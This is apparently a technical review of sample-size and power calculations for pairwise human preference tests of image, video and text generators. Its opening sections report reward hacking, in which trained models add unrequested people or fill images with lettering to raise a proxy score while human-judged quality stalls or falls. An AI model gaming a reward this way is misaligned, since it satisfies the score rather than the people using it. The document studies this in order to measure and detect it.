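# Statistical power and sample size for pairwise human preference tests of generative models

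## Pairwise preference tests and the problem of proxy rewards

A pairwise preference test compares two generative models, which are programs that produce images, video, audio or text from a written request (the prompt). People judge two outputs made from the same prompt, one from each model, and choose the one they prefer. Researchers count the choices and test whether the imbalance is larger than chance would produce.

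Developers can also compare models more cheaply by computing an automatic score. They train models to raise such scores too, and a score can rise a lot while people come to like the outputs slightly less. For example, people might pick the newer model 48% of the time instead of 50%. A test with 100 human judgments has almost no chance of detecting a loss that small.

### What happens in one trial

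In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as they compared images. Thirty people did 60 trials each. In each trial, the participant looked at a cross in the middle of the screen for two seconds, then saw the prompt with two images side by side in random left-right order. They pressed an arrow key to choose an image, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They had no time limit or list of criteria. A choice took 11 seconds on average, and participants reported high confidence in an average of only 28 of their 60 choices. The researchers had removed images with severe faults, so the pairs differed subtly, as two versions of one model often do.

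One rater's answer to one pair is a judgment, and the judgments collected on one prompt are its ratings per prompt.

Raters comparing two particular models must not know which is which. *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video models, labels the clips "Video A" and "Video B", randomly assigns their sides for each pair, and locks the vote buttons for ten seconds so that raters watch at least one full loop. Randomizing the sides ensures that a rater's tendency to favour one side of the screen helps both models equally. *AVGen-Bench* (2026) uses a similar blind procedure for video with sound and displays the required speech beside the clips. It uses comparisons instead of grades on the grounds that people find it easier to say which of two voices sounds more natural than to give each voice a mark, and do so more consistently.

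Papers handle ties differently. *Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) offered "left", "right" and "same", and left the "same" answers out of the win rate. *WorldJen* has no tie option, so raters who can't distinguish two clips use "slightly better" for their best guess. *PreviewDiff* (2026) asked raters to pick the best of three outputs and dropped ties because raters chose them so often on questions of style.

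Offering a tie option affects the result. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters see no difference, 36 prefer the older model and 24 prefer the newer. With a tie option, the newer model's win rate (the share of non-tied judgments in its favour) is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Without one, if the undecided raters guess evenly, it is 44 out of 100, or 44%. The preference margin, which is the win rate minus one half, shrinks from −0.10 to −0.06, but is based on 100 judgments instead of 60.

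Majority voting also changes the win rate. *Alchemist* (2025) had three professional assessors judge each pair and kept the majority verdict. If each assessor independently picks the newer model with probability 48%, the majority picks it 47% of the time, so a majority-vote win rate is not interchangeable with a win rate over individual judgments. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) collected three forced choices per pair but reported the win rate over individual judgments.

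### Training against a proxy reward

A proxy reward is an automatic score that stands in for human opinion during training. Many such scores come from pairwise judgments. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collects more than half a million records, each with a prompt, two images and a label for the preferred image or a tie. It uses them to train PickScore, a model that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number predicting human preference. Other rewards check something narrower, such as a text-reading program that compares the words in the picture with the words in the prompt. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) trains image models on both this kind of reward and PickScore.

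In *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), the image model generates a batch of images from the training prompts, and the reward model scores each one. An update then changes the image model's parameters to make high-scoring images more probable, and the changed model generates the next batch. Such training usually includes a penalty that discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point, though *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling* omitted it from most experiments because it slowed training. Kim and colleagues also used the reward to decide when to stop, keeping the earliest checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) at which the number of images outscoring the original model's reached its maximum.

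In *Flow-Map GRPO* (2026), training with PickScore as the reward raised the PickScore of two fast image generators by more than two points. It also improved most of the other automatic metrics in the comparison, so a gain on a proxy reward may reflect a real improvement.

A reward model learns from a limited set of examples, and training pushes the image model's outputs away from them. Any feature that the reward model wrongly credits then becomes an easy way to raise the score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model that gave higher scores to images with people in them. The image model began adding people that the prompts hadn't asked for, and shifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't specify a style. *GDRO* (2026) describes models that were trained on a text-reading score and produced images dominated by lettering. The score reached its maximum of 1.0, but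 most of the other detail disappeared.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, assembled 202 image pairs to test reward models. In each pair, one image was sound and the other had a visible defect such as a distorted object. HPS, a widely used preference score, rated the sound image higher in 108 pairs, close to the 101 expected by chance. ImageReward did best of the eight existing rewards, with 133. If a score does not fall when an object is distorted, training on that score does not discourage the distortion.

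Reward overoptimisation, which much of the image literature calls reward hacking, occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward after human-perceived quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. A quality reversal occurs when people prefer an earlier model to a later one with a higher proxy reward.

### The rise-then-fall curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the best-known measurement of overoptimisation. It examines how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as optimisation against a proxy continues. Gao and colleagues judged human labels too expensive for this, since detecting small effects takes many labels and fitting a curve takes many measurements. Instead, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and defined its scores as true quality. They used its preferences between pairs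 of answers to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised against the proxies and tracked how the gold score changed.

It rose, peaked and fell. To describe the curve they measured how far the optimised model had moved from the initial one, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and set $d$ equal to its square root. One of their methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. There the gold score followed

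$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy, for instance on its size. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the kind of training described above, the fitted curve was $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$, which also turns down eventually. The authors chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and only then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$ to check it.

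If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting outputs by proxy score would partly favor those with lucky noise. Quality would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall in quality mainly to outputs leaving the range on which the proxy was trained, where the link between proxy and quality weakens.

These experiments did not involve images, and no person judged the optimised answers. The paper warns that the synthetic setting might not transfer, because reward models correlate with one another. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and concluded that the KL divergence a preference dataset can safely support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons in it. That study also used text, with a model in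 place of people. Both papers give good reason to expect a turning point in an image or audio model, but neither shows where it lies or how large a drop people would notice.

### Why the answer has to come from people

A second automatic score can catch some cases of reward overoptimization, but not faults that both scores fail to detect. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, train on one reward model and check the result with others. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, a held-out PickScore rose along with the proxy at first, then stalled or declined. But *GRPO-Guard* (2025) describes baseline models whose PickScore results showed no significant drop although their images were plainly degrading, and Hong and colleagues found the same insensitivity to defects in rewards of quite different design.

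A score that agrees with people on ordinary images can still misjudge a model trained against it. The AI reviewer in *Generation Navigator* (2026) matched human preference on about 70% of the pairs where neither the reviewer nor the humans called a tie. If its errors affected both models equally, thousands of comparisons would still show which one people prefer. Training one model against the score makes the errors uneven, because it steers that model towards outputs that the score overrates. *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026) gives essentially this reason for adding a human test on 30 prompts. Human-perceived quality depends on how people react, so a sample of their reactions measures it directly, though with sampling error.

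Human preference tests have large sampling error, whereas a reward model can measure the difference between two models' scores very precisely. It normally gives the same image the same score each time, and it can score thousands of images at little cost. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) averaged its automatic scores over five images per prompt to reduce sampling noise, while its human study had 18 participants and 60 prompts. But this precision applies only to the score, and no fixed formula converts a score difference into a win rate. The same two-point gain in PickScore could accompany a win rate of 60% or 48%.

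Each human judgment is scored as 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. When opinion is nearly even, the standard deviation of one judgment (its typical distance from the average) is about 0.5. A margin of two percentage points, or 0.02, is one twenty-fifth of that.

### One hundred judgments, split 52 to 48

Suppose that 100 raters each judge a different pair of outputs, and 52 prefer the older checkpoint while 48 prefer the newer. The newer checkpoint's win rate is 48%, which is a margin of −0.02 from an even split, yet its proxy reward has risen sharply. Is this a quality reversal, in which quality fell as the proxy reward rose?

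A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, here that people have no overall preference and the true win rate is 50%. The 100 judgments would then behave like 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 52 to 48, called the p-value, would be about 76%. Researchers compare the p-value with a significance level fixed in advance, normally 5%, which limits how often the test finds a preference when there is none. With 100 judgments, a split must be at least 61 to 39 to be significant at that level, so 52 to 48 is far from significant. *Alchemist* uses this two-sided binomial test for its side-by-side comparisons.

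The 95% confidence interval is more informative. It is the range of true win rates reasonably consistent with the data, constructed so that 95% of such intervals would contain the true value. Here it runs from about 38% to 58%, so either the older or the newer checkpoint could be better by a wide margin.

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. If the true win rate is 48%, a study with 100 judgments has a power of about 5%, barely above its false-positive rate. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a larger difference, in which 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A sample of 100 people then has a power of over 80%, and a sample of 25 has about 30%. A study's minimum detectable margin is the smallest margin it would detect with 80% power. For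 100 independent judgments, this is a little under 15 points. The binomial calculation gives the number of judgments needed for smaller margins.

Low power also distorts significant results, as Card and colleagues stress. With 100 judgments, a true loss of two points reaches significance only if the observed difference is at least 11 points, and roughly one in eight of these significant results would favour the wrong checkpoint. A non-significant result is not evidence that the models are equal. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed large collections of human preferences and concluded that too few judgments are often the reason an evaluation is inconclusive.

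### Where the variation comes from

The coin-toss calculation assumes that judgments are independent. Real judgments vary for four reasons, some of which affect many judgments at once.

A newer checkpoint may do better on portraits and worse on street scenes, so the win rate depends on which prompts the researchers chose. *Naïve PAINE* (2026) found that the prompt influenced the range of automatic preference scores more than the choice of image model did. This finding concerns the level of automatic scores, not human judgments or the difference between two models, but it shows how much prompts differ.

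Another is the random seed, the number that sets the noise an image generator starts from. With the same model and prompt, a new seed produces a different picture, sometimes a much better one. *Naïve PAINE* also found almost no correlation between the same starting noise's scores on different prompts, so a seed that works well for one prompt may not work well for another.

Raters also differ in what they look for, such as colour or the correct number of fingers. In *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), nine people graded images from one to five, and their grades were concordant on 69.8% of image pairs. Part of that disagreement is taste and would persist if the same people graded the images again.

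The rest is residual noise. A rater who sees the same pair twice may answer differently, especially when the choice was close to a guess.

If ten raters judge one pair of images, they all see the same prompt and the same two seeds. Averaging their answers evens out differences in taste and momentary guesses, but if the pair happens to favor the newer checkpoint, all ten answers are biased toward it.

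## The binomial calculation for independent judgments

If every judgment comes from a new prompt and a new rater, a test needs about 4,900 non-tied judgments to have 80% power to detect a two-point loss. Reusing prompts or raters usually raises that number, so the figures that follow are best cases.

### From a margin to a number of judgments

Let $n$ be the number of non-tied judgments and $\hat p$ the share of them that favour the newer model. The standard error of $\hat p$, its typical distance from the true win rate $p$, is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Near an even split, this is very close to $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Dividing the observed margin by its standard error gives the test statistic

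$$z = 2\sqrt{n}\,\left(\hat p - \tfrac12\right).$$

If people have no overall preference, $z$ approximately follows the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. 5% of that distribution lies outside ±1.96, so a result is significant at the 5% level when $z$ falls outside those limits.

If the true margin is $\delta$, the distribution of $z$ keeps its spread but its centre moves to $2\sqrt n\,\delta$. For 80% of studies to pass the limit, the centre must lie 0.84 standard deviations beyond it. This means that $2\sqrt n\,|\delta| = 1.96 + 0.84$. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, state the same condition for any normally distributed estimate: power is 80% when the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving for $n$ gives

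$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the significance level, $1-\beta$ is the power, and $z_q$ is the value below which a share $q$ of the normal distribution lies. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84.

| True margin (either direction) | Win rate if the newer model is worse | Judgments for 80% power | Judgments for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40% | 196 | 263 |
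| 0.05 | 45% | 785 | 1,051 |
| 0.03 | 47% | 2,180 | 2,919 |
| 0.02 | 48% | 4,906 | 6,567 |

The margin enters as a square, so halving it quadruples the number of judgments. Turned round, the formula gives the minimum detectable margin of a study whose size is already fixed:

$$\delta_{\min} \approx \frac{1.4}{\sqrt n}.$$

The smallest departure from a 50% win rate that a test can reliably detect is about 10 percentage points with 200 judgments, 4.4 with 1,000 and 1.4 with 10,000. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, recommend reporting the smallest detectable difference for every evaluation. They studied machine-translation comparisons at Microsoft in which people graded translations from 0 to 100, with about 1,200 grades per comparison. The English-to-French comparisons could reliably detect a difference of 3.8 points on that scale,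 but the median difference between systems was 1.2.

The formula needs $\delta$, which nobody knows in advance. Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments. In one of Lee's examples, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which implies about 731 judgments for 90% power. But the 95% confidence interval for that pilot's margin runs from about −8 to +20 points. Detecting a true margin of 20 points would take fewer than 70 judgments, while detecting one near zero would take an almost unlimited number. Gelman and Carlin add that promising preliminary estimates tend to be too large, which leads to follow-up studies that are too small.

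It is safer to decide before collecting data how large a loss would matter, say two points, and choose the sample size to detect it. The real loss may still be smaller, as Gelman and Carlin also warn, and the study will then have less power than intended.

### The exact test and the approximation

NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives a slightly fuller formula. It uses the standard deviation under the null hypothesis for the significance term and the standard deviation at the true win rate for the power term. For a win rate of 48% these are 0.5 and 0.4996, so the required sample size changes by two or three judgments. The page also gives a continuity correction, which adds $1/\delta$ judgments, or 50 for a two-point margin, because the normal distribution is continuous while wins are whole numbers.

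The exact binomial test adds up the probabilities of the possible counts without using the normal distribution. Since no whole-number cut-off gives a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, the test uses the cut-off whose rate is closest to 5% without exceeding it. With 100 judgments, significance requires a split of at least 61 to 39, and the actual rate is 3.5%. *Robust statistical inference for the matched net benefit* (2020), which deals with clinical trials on matched patients, cites evidence that the exact test is too conservative and lacks power.

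Whole-number cut-offs also mean that an extra judgment can lower the power. If the true win rate is 60%, the exact test has 80% power with 199 judgments but about 79% with 200, because the number of wins needed for significance rises from 114 to 115. The choice of test hardly matters in studies large enough to detect a two-point loss (a win rate of 48%). With 4,906 judgments, the exact test has about 79% power to detect a loss of this size.

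### Ties

If a share $t$ of the answers are ties, researchers must collect about $n/(1-t)$ judgments to get $n$ decisive ones. Lee examined heavily sampled pairs of chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. The median tie rate was 11%, but it rose to 21% among pairs with margins of ten points or less. At 21%, a study that needs 4,906 decisive judgments has to collect about 6,200.

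Counting each tie as half a win leads to the same total. The average score is then $\tfrac12 + (1-t)\delta$, so ties shrink the margin by a factor of $1-t$. But a tie sits in the middle of the scale and adds almost nothing to the variance, which falls from about $\tfrac14$ to about $(1-t)/4$. The total number of judgments, $N$, is therefore

$$N \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,(1-t)/4}{(1-t)^2\,\delta^2} = \frac{n}{1-t}.$$

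Lee is more pessimistic about half-votes. In Lee's data, they reduce a margin at the low end from 0.133 to 0.105, which raises the stated requirement from 186 judgments to 300. That increase ignores the smaller variance. If both margins describe the same pair of models, about 21% of judgments are ties. Correcting the variance then lowers the requirement from 300 to about 235, which is also the total needed, including ties, to get 186 decisive judgments.

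An example from Card and colleagues fits the same rule, although it compares two classifiers by accuracy. The classifiers are both right or both wrong on 90% of items, and the better one is right on 60% of the rest. The formula requires 196 of these decisive items, or about 1,960 items in total. In their simulation, 2,000 items gave nearly 80% power and 500 gave about 25%.

*A trinomial test for paired data when there are many ties* (2011) argues that dropping ties wastes information, and reports that a test that keeps them has more power. A gain in power is plausible for small samples, where the exact binomial test is conservative. The paper also claims a substantial advantage in large samples, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, since a tie between two close models gives almost no information about which one people prefer.

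However, offering a tie option can reduce the number of judgments needed. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 raters saw no difference and the others split 36 to 24. With a tie option, 80% power takes about 330 judgments in total. If the undecided raters have to guess, it takes about 545, because their guesses add noise. The real saving is probably smaller, since some people guess anyway. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that a sizable share of people who compare two identical samples report a preference even when they could answer "no preference".

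### Is the human gain smaller than the proxy predicts?

A sharp rise in proxy reward suggests that people should clearly prefer the newer model. Testing for a clear preference takes far fewer judgments than testing for a small loss.

Many reward models are trained on pairwise choices using a rule that converts a score difference $\Delta$ into a predicted win rate of $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. A difference of 1 predicts a win rate of 73%. The rule may fail for a generative model trained to increase the score, so the 73% is a hypothesis to test with human judgments.

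The null hypothesis is now the predicted win rate of 73%. If people actually have no preference, the true win rate is 50%, which is 23 points lower. NIST's formula then gives about 43 judgments for 90% power at the two-sided 5% level, and the continuity correction adds four or five. The number grows as the true win rate gets closer to 73%, to about 130 at 60% and about 330 at 65%.

The 100 judgments that split 52 to 48 in favour of the older checkpoint can't establish whether quality fell. They do show that the proxy overstated the gain, because the confidence interval for the newer checkpoint's win rate, 38% to 58%, excludes the proxy's 73%.

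The predicted win rate should be the average of the predictions for individual prompts. If the score difference is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, the predicted win rate is 69%. Predicting from the average difference of 1 would instead give 73% and overstate the proxy's error.

### Is the new model worse by less than two points?

A developer who wants to release the newer checkpoint may only need to show that any loss is small. The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is that the loss is at least as large as a margin fixed in advance. With a margin of two percentage points, the developer tries to reject the null hypothesis that the win rate is 48% or lower.

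Only a high win rate counts against that hypothesis, so the test is one-sided and puts the whole 5% in one tail. This lowers the limit from 1.96 to 1.645. If the models are in fact equal, the truth lies two points above the null hypothesis, and 80% power requires

$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+0.84)^2}{4 \times 0.02^2} \approx 3{,}900.$$

With that many judgments, the developer can claim non-inferiority if the observed win rate is at least 49.3%.

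The required number of judgments depends heavily on the assumption that the models are equal. If the newer model is one point worse, only one point separates the true difference from the null hypothesis, and the number rises to about 15,500. If it is one point better, about 1,700 judgments are enough. Assuming equality is therefore optimistic when the developer already suspects that the newer checkpoint is overoptimised.

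A checkpoint can pass the test even if it is slightly worse than the older one. A checkpoint with a true win rate of 49% is non-inferior by this standard, and a study with 40,000 judgments would probably find it both significantly worse than the older checkpoint and non-inferior to it. Quality could therefore decline over a run of checkpoints that each pass against their predecessor, so each checkpoint should be compared with a fixed reference model.

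### Has quality fallen by two points?

To demonstrate a reversal, a researcher must reject equality in favour of the older checkpoint. If the newer checkpoint's true win rate is 48%, a two-sided test needs 4,906 judgments for 80% power, and a one-sided test needs about 3,900, roughly a fifth fewer. The one-sided test is legitimate if the researcher chooses the direction before seeing any data and reports even a large win for the newer checkpoint as a failure to find a reversal. Choosing the direction after looking at the results doubles the false-positive rate.

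The one-sided reversal test and the non-inferiority test need the same number of judgments because both distinguish 48% from 50%, but they limit different errors to 5%. The reversal test wrongly declares an equal checkpoint worse 5% of the time and misses a real two-point loss 20% of the time. The non-inferiority test passes a checkpoint with a real two-point loss at most 5% of the time and fails an equal one 20% of the time. It therefore better suits a developer whose main worry is releasing a worse model.

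### Significant results from small studies

Suppose the true win rate is 48% and a study has 200 judgments. The standard error is 3.5 points, so the true win rate is 0.57 standard errors below 50%, and power is about 9%.

Gelman and Carlin describe two errors that can affect significant results in such a study. A sign error, or Type S error, is a significant result in the wrong direction, and here about 7% of significant results would wrongly favour the newer checkpoint. The exaggeration ratio, or Type M error, is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. With 200 judgments, a margin must reach about 6.9 points to be significant, so every significant estimate is at least about 3.5 times as large as the true effect, and the average is 4.3 times as large.

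| Judgments | Power against a two-point loss | Share of significant results with the wrong sign | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9% | 7% | 4.3 times |
| 500 | 15% | 1.5% | 2.8 times |
| 1,000 | 24% | 0.3% | 2.0 times |
| 2,000 | 43% | under 0.1% | 1.5 times |
| 4,906 | 80% | almost none | 1.1 times |

According to Gelman and Carlin, statistically significant results are prone to exaggerating the effect when power is below 50%, and to getting its sign wrong when power is below about 10%. If a model's true win rate is 48%, these power levels correspond to about 2,400 and 260 judgments.

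A study that looks large can still have these problems. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference was significant (p = 0.015), but earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any real difference would be well under one percentage point. Even if it were a full point, 19% of significant results from a study like this would have the wrong sign, and significant results would exaggerate the size of the difference eightfold on average.

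The assumed effect has to come from outside the study. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power from the observed result, and Gelman and Carlin point out that a significant estimate from a small study is likely to be inflated. Using that estimate to calculate power makes the study look more powerful than it was.

Statisticians disagree about how useful these error rates are. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, Lakens and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers would do better to test against a minimum effect, as a non-inferiority test does, and to report the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would be significant. In an earlier blog post, *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), Lakens quotes Gelman as saying that he sees the calculations as having mainly "rhetorical value" for designing studies and interpreting results. The critical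 effect size requires no guess about the true effect. For a pairwise test it is about $0.98/\sqrt n$, so in a study of 200 judgments only margins above 6.9 points would be significant. Knowing this gives a reader most of the warning that the error rates provide. The sign error rate is still useful when the true margin is probably tiny, because the critical effect size doesn't show that the observed direction may be wrong.

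### Non-significance and repeated testing

With 200 judgments, a non-significant result occurs 95% of the time if the models are equal and 91% of the time if there is a two-point loss, so it provides hardly any evidence for equality. Even a split of 100 to 100 leaves a confidence interval from 43% to 57%. With 4,906 judgments, a two-point loss would produce a non-significant result only 20% of the time, so such a result would be much stronger evidence for equality.

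Showing that two models are equal to within two points requires an equivalence test, which has to rule out a larger difference in either direction. If the models really are equal, the test needs about 5,400 judgments for 80% power, with each of its two one-sided tests at the 5% significance level.

Collecting another batch after an inconclusive result and testing again raises the overall false-positive rate above 5%, because each test is another chance to get a significant result by luck. Wei and colleagues examine a standard remedy, which is to plan the tests in advance and use a stricter threshold at each one. For three tests, the threshold is a p-value of 0.0221. In simulations that resampled Microsoft's translation grades, this approach matched the average power of 1,200 grades with 990.

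That saving comes from pairs of systems that differ clearly, and Wei and colleagues found that the stricter threshold reduces power for small differences. They also tried stopping whenever the p-value at a look was above 0.5, reasoning that such comparisons were unlikely to become significant. This rule suits a team that doesn't care about small differences but is a poor choice for finding a two-point loss. If a study planned for 4,906 judgments applied it after the first third, it would stop about one time in six even though the loss was real.

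### A loss on one fifth of the prompts

Overoptimisation may damage only some kinds of output, such as images containing text. Suppose one fifth of prompts are affected and the researcher samples prompts in that proportion. The overall margin is then one fifth of the margin on the affected prompts plus four fifths of the margin on the rest. The table gives the total number of judgments needed for 80% power.

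| Margin on the affected fifth | Margin elsewhere | Overall margin | Total, testing the overall win rate | Total, testing the affected fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | −0.02 | 4,900 | 980 |
| −0.02 | 0 | −0.004 | 122,600 | 24,500 |
| −0.04 | +0.01 | 0 | no number is enough | 6,100 |

When the other prompts show no difference, testing the affected fifth separately cuts the total number of judgments needed by a factor of five, even though it discards four fifths of them. Collecting judgments only on the affected prompts cuts the total by another factor of five, back to 4,900 for a two-point loss on those prompts. In the last row, gains on other prompts exactly cancel the loss, so a larger study would only estimate the overall margin of zero more precisely.

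These savings require the researcher to name the affected group before seeing the results. Someone who divides the prompts into five groups and tests each at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm when the models are equal. Testing each group at 1% keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting a two-point loss in one group then takes about 7,300 judgments per group, or 36,500 in total.

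Lee analyses a two-stage test. The first stage collects a few judgments on each type of prompt and selects the types with the largest squared margins. The second stage collects the remaining judgments on those types, and the test uses only these new judgments. In Lee's simulations, this method beat proportional sampling when a few types accounted for most of the difference between the models. It did worse when the difference was spread evenly, because the first stage used up judgments without finding types worth concentrating on.

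The method is unlikely to find a small reversal. With five types of prompt, Lee's guideline for the first stage gives about 17 judgments per type. A margin estimated from 17 judgments has a standard error of 12 points, so a two-point loss would barely affect which types the researcher kept. Squaring the margins also treats gains and losses alike. If the second stage keeps one type on which the newer model wins and another on which it loses, the two results offset each other in a binomial test on the pooled judgments, so the researcher has to test each type separately to find the loss.

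## Clustering by prompt and rater

The figure of 4,906 judgments for a two-point loss is too low for most studies, in which several raters judge each pair of outputs and each rater judges many pairs. Two judgments that share a prompt or a rater agree more often than two unrelated ones, so the second adds less information than the first.

### The design effect

With a win for the newer model scored as 1 and a loss as 0, the score that rater $j$ gives on prompt $i$ is

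$$y_{ij} = \tfrac12 + \delta + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the win rate on prompt $i$ minus the overall win rate, and $b_j$ is the same difference for rater $j$. The residual $e_{ij}$ is everything else, including a rater's liking for a particular picture. The variance of a judgment, $\sigma^2$, is the sum of the prompt variance $\sigma_a^2$, the rater variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the residual variance $\sigma_e^2$, and is about ¼ near an even split. The intraclass correlations are the prompt and rater shares of this variance, $\rho_{\text{prompt}} = \sigma_a^2/\sigma^2$ and $\rho_{\text{rater}} = \sigma_b^2/\sigma^2$.

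Suppose that $P$ prompts receive $R$ ratings each and $J$ raters make $m$ judgments each, so that the total is $N = PR = Jm$. The overall win rate then averages $P$ prompt effects, $J$ rater effects and $N$ residuals:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{J} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{N}.$$

With independent judgments the variance would be $\sigma^2/N$. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of judgments needed:

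$$D = 1 + (R-1)\,\rho_{\text{prompt}} + (m-1)\,\rho_{\text{rater}}.$$

Take a study with 200 prompts, ten ratings per prompt and 40 raters who judge 50 pairs each. Let $\rho_{\text{prompt}}$ be 0.2, which means that win rates on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 22 points. Let $\rho_{\text{rater}}$ be 0.05, which gives individual raters a standard deviation of 11 points. Then

$$D = 1 + 9 \times 0.2 + 49 \times 0.05 = 5.25.$$

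The 2,000 judgments carry as much information as 381 independent ones, so the minimum detectable margin is 7.2 points instead of 3.1. The rater correlation is a quarter of the prompt correlation, but it adds more to $D$ because each rater makes so many judgments. To detect a two-point loss with the same workloads, the study would need about 25,800 judgments.

An ordinary binomial test on these 2,000 judgments ignores the clustering, so its standard error is less than half the correct size. Even if people have no overall preference between the two models, the test reports a significant difference about 39% of the time.

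Design effects of this size occur in practice. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran 36 code-editing tasks with 13 replicates each. Its design effect, $1 + 12\rho$, ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome. The original sample-size calculation had treated the replicates as independent, and the paper concludes that only more tasks would have raised the study's power. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for groups of related questions made the standard error of a language model's test score 1.1 to 3 times as large, and the upper figure corresponds to a design effect of about nine. These ratios are a poor guide to $\rho$ in a preference test because they are for one model's score. Shared question difficulty adds to the correlation in that score, but some of it cancels when two models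 answer the same questions.

### One rating per prompt

With one rating per prompt, $R - 1$ is zero, so the prompt term disappears from the design effect however much the prompts differ. Suppose the newer model wins 30% of judgments on half the prompts and 66% on the other half. A judgment on a randomly chosen prompt favours the newer model with probability 48%, and its variance is 0.48 × 0.52, the same as if every prompt had a win rate of 48%, so the binomial calculation already includes the differences between prompts. A second rating on the same prompt adds less information than a rating on a new prompt because it shares the first rating's prompt effect.

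The rater term remains whenever one person judges several prompts. In the example above, spreading the 2,000 judgments over 2,000 prompts would lower $D$ from 5.25 to 3.45. To remove the rest of the inflation, the researcher would also have to recruit more raters.

The random seed adds a level between the prompt and the judgment. A researcher can generate several pairs of outputs for one prompt, each from new seeds, and divide the $R$ ratings among them. If $K$ raters see each pair, the design effect becomes

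$$D = 1 + (R-1)\,\rho_{\text{prompt}} + (K-1)\,\rho_{\text{seed}} + (m-1)\,\rho_{\text{rater}},$$

where $\rho_{\text{seed}}$ is the extra share of variance common to judgments of the same pair. When everyone sees the same pair, $K$ equals $R$ and the data can't separate the two shares. Suppose the 0.2 in the example is half prompt and half seed. Ten ratings of one pair add 1.8 to the design effect, while one rating of each of ten pairs adds 0.9. Showing every rater a fresh pair is therefore worthwhile for images, which cost little to generate. For video, a second pair on an old prompt costs almost as much as a pair on a new prompt, and the new prompt removes both kinds of repetition.

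### The ceiling on power

Adding raters shrinks the rater and residual parts of the variance but leaves the prompt part, $\sigma_a^2/P$, as it was. With 200 prompts and $\rho_{\text{prompt}} = 0.2$, even an unlimited number of raters leaves a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.0158,$$

and 2.8 times that is a minimum detectable margin of 4.4 points. The power to detect a two-point loss never rises above about 24%. The table assumes a new rater for every judgment.

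| Ratings per prompt | Judgments | Minimum detectable margin with 200 prompts | With a new prompt for every judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 9.9 points | 9.9 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 10,000 | 4.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4.4 points | 0 |

Unlimited ratings on $P$ prompts give as much information as one rating on each of $P/\rho_{\text{prompt}}$ prompts, where $\rho_{\text{prompt}}$ is the correlation between ratings of the same prompt. For example, if $\rho_{\text{prompt}} = 0.2$, unlimited ratings on 200 prompts give as much information as 1,000 people who each judge a different prompt.

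To detect a two-point loss with 80% power, a study has to satisfy

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{prompt}}}{P} + \frac{\rho_{\text{rater}}}{J} + \frac{1-\rho_{\text{prompt}}-\rho_{\text{rater}}}{N} \le \frac{1}{4906}.$$

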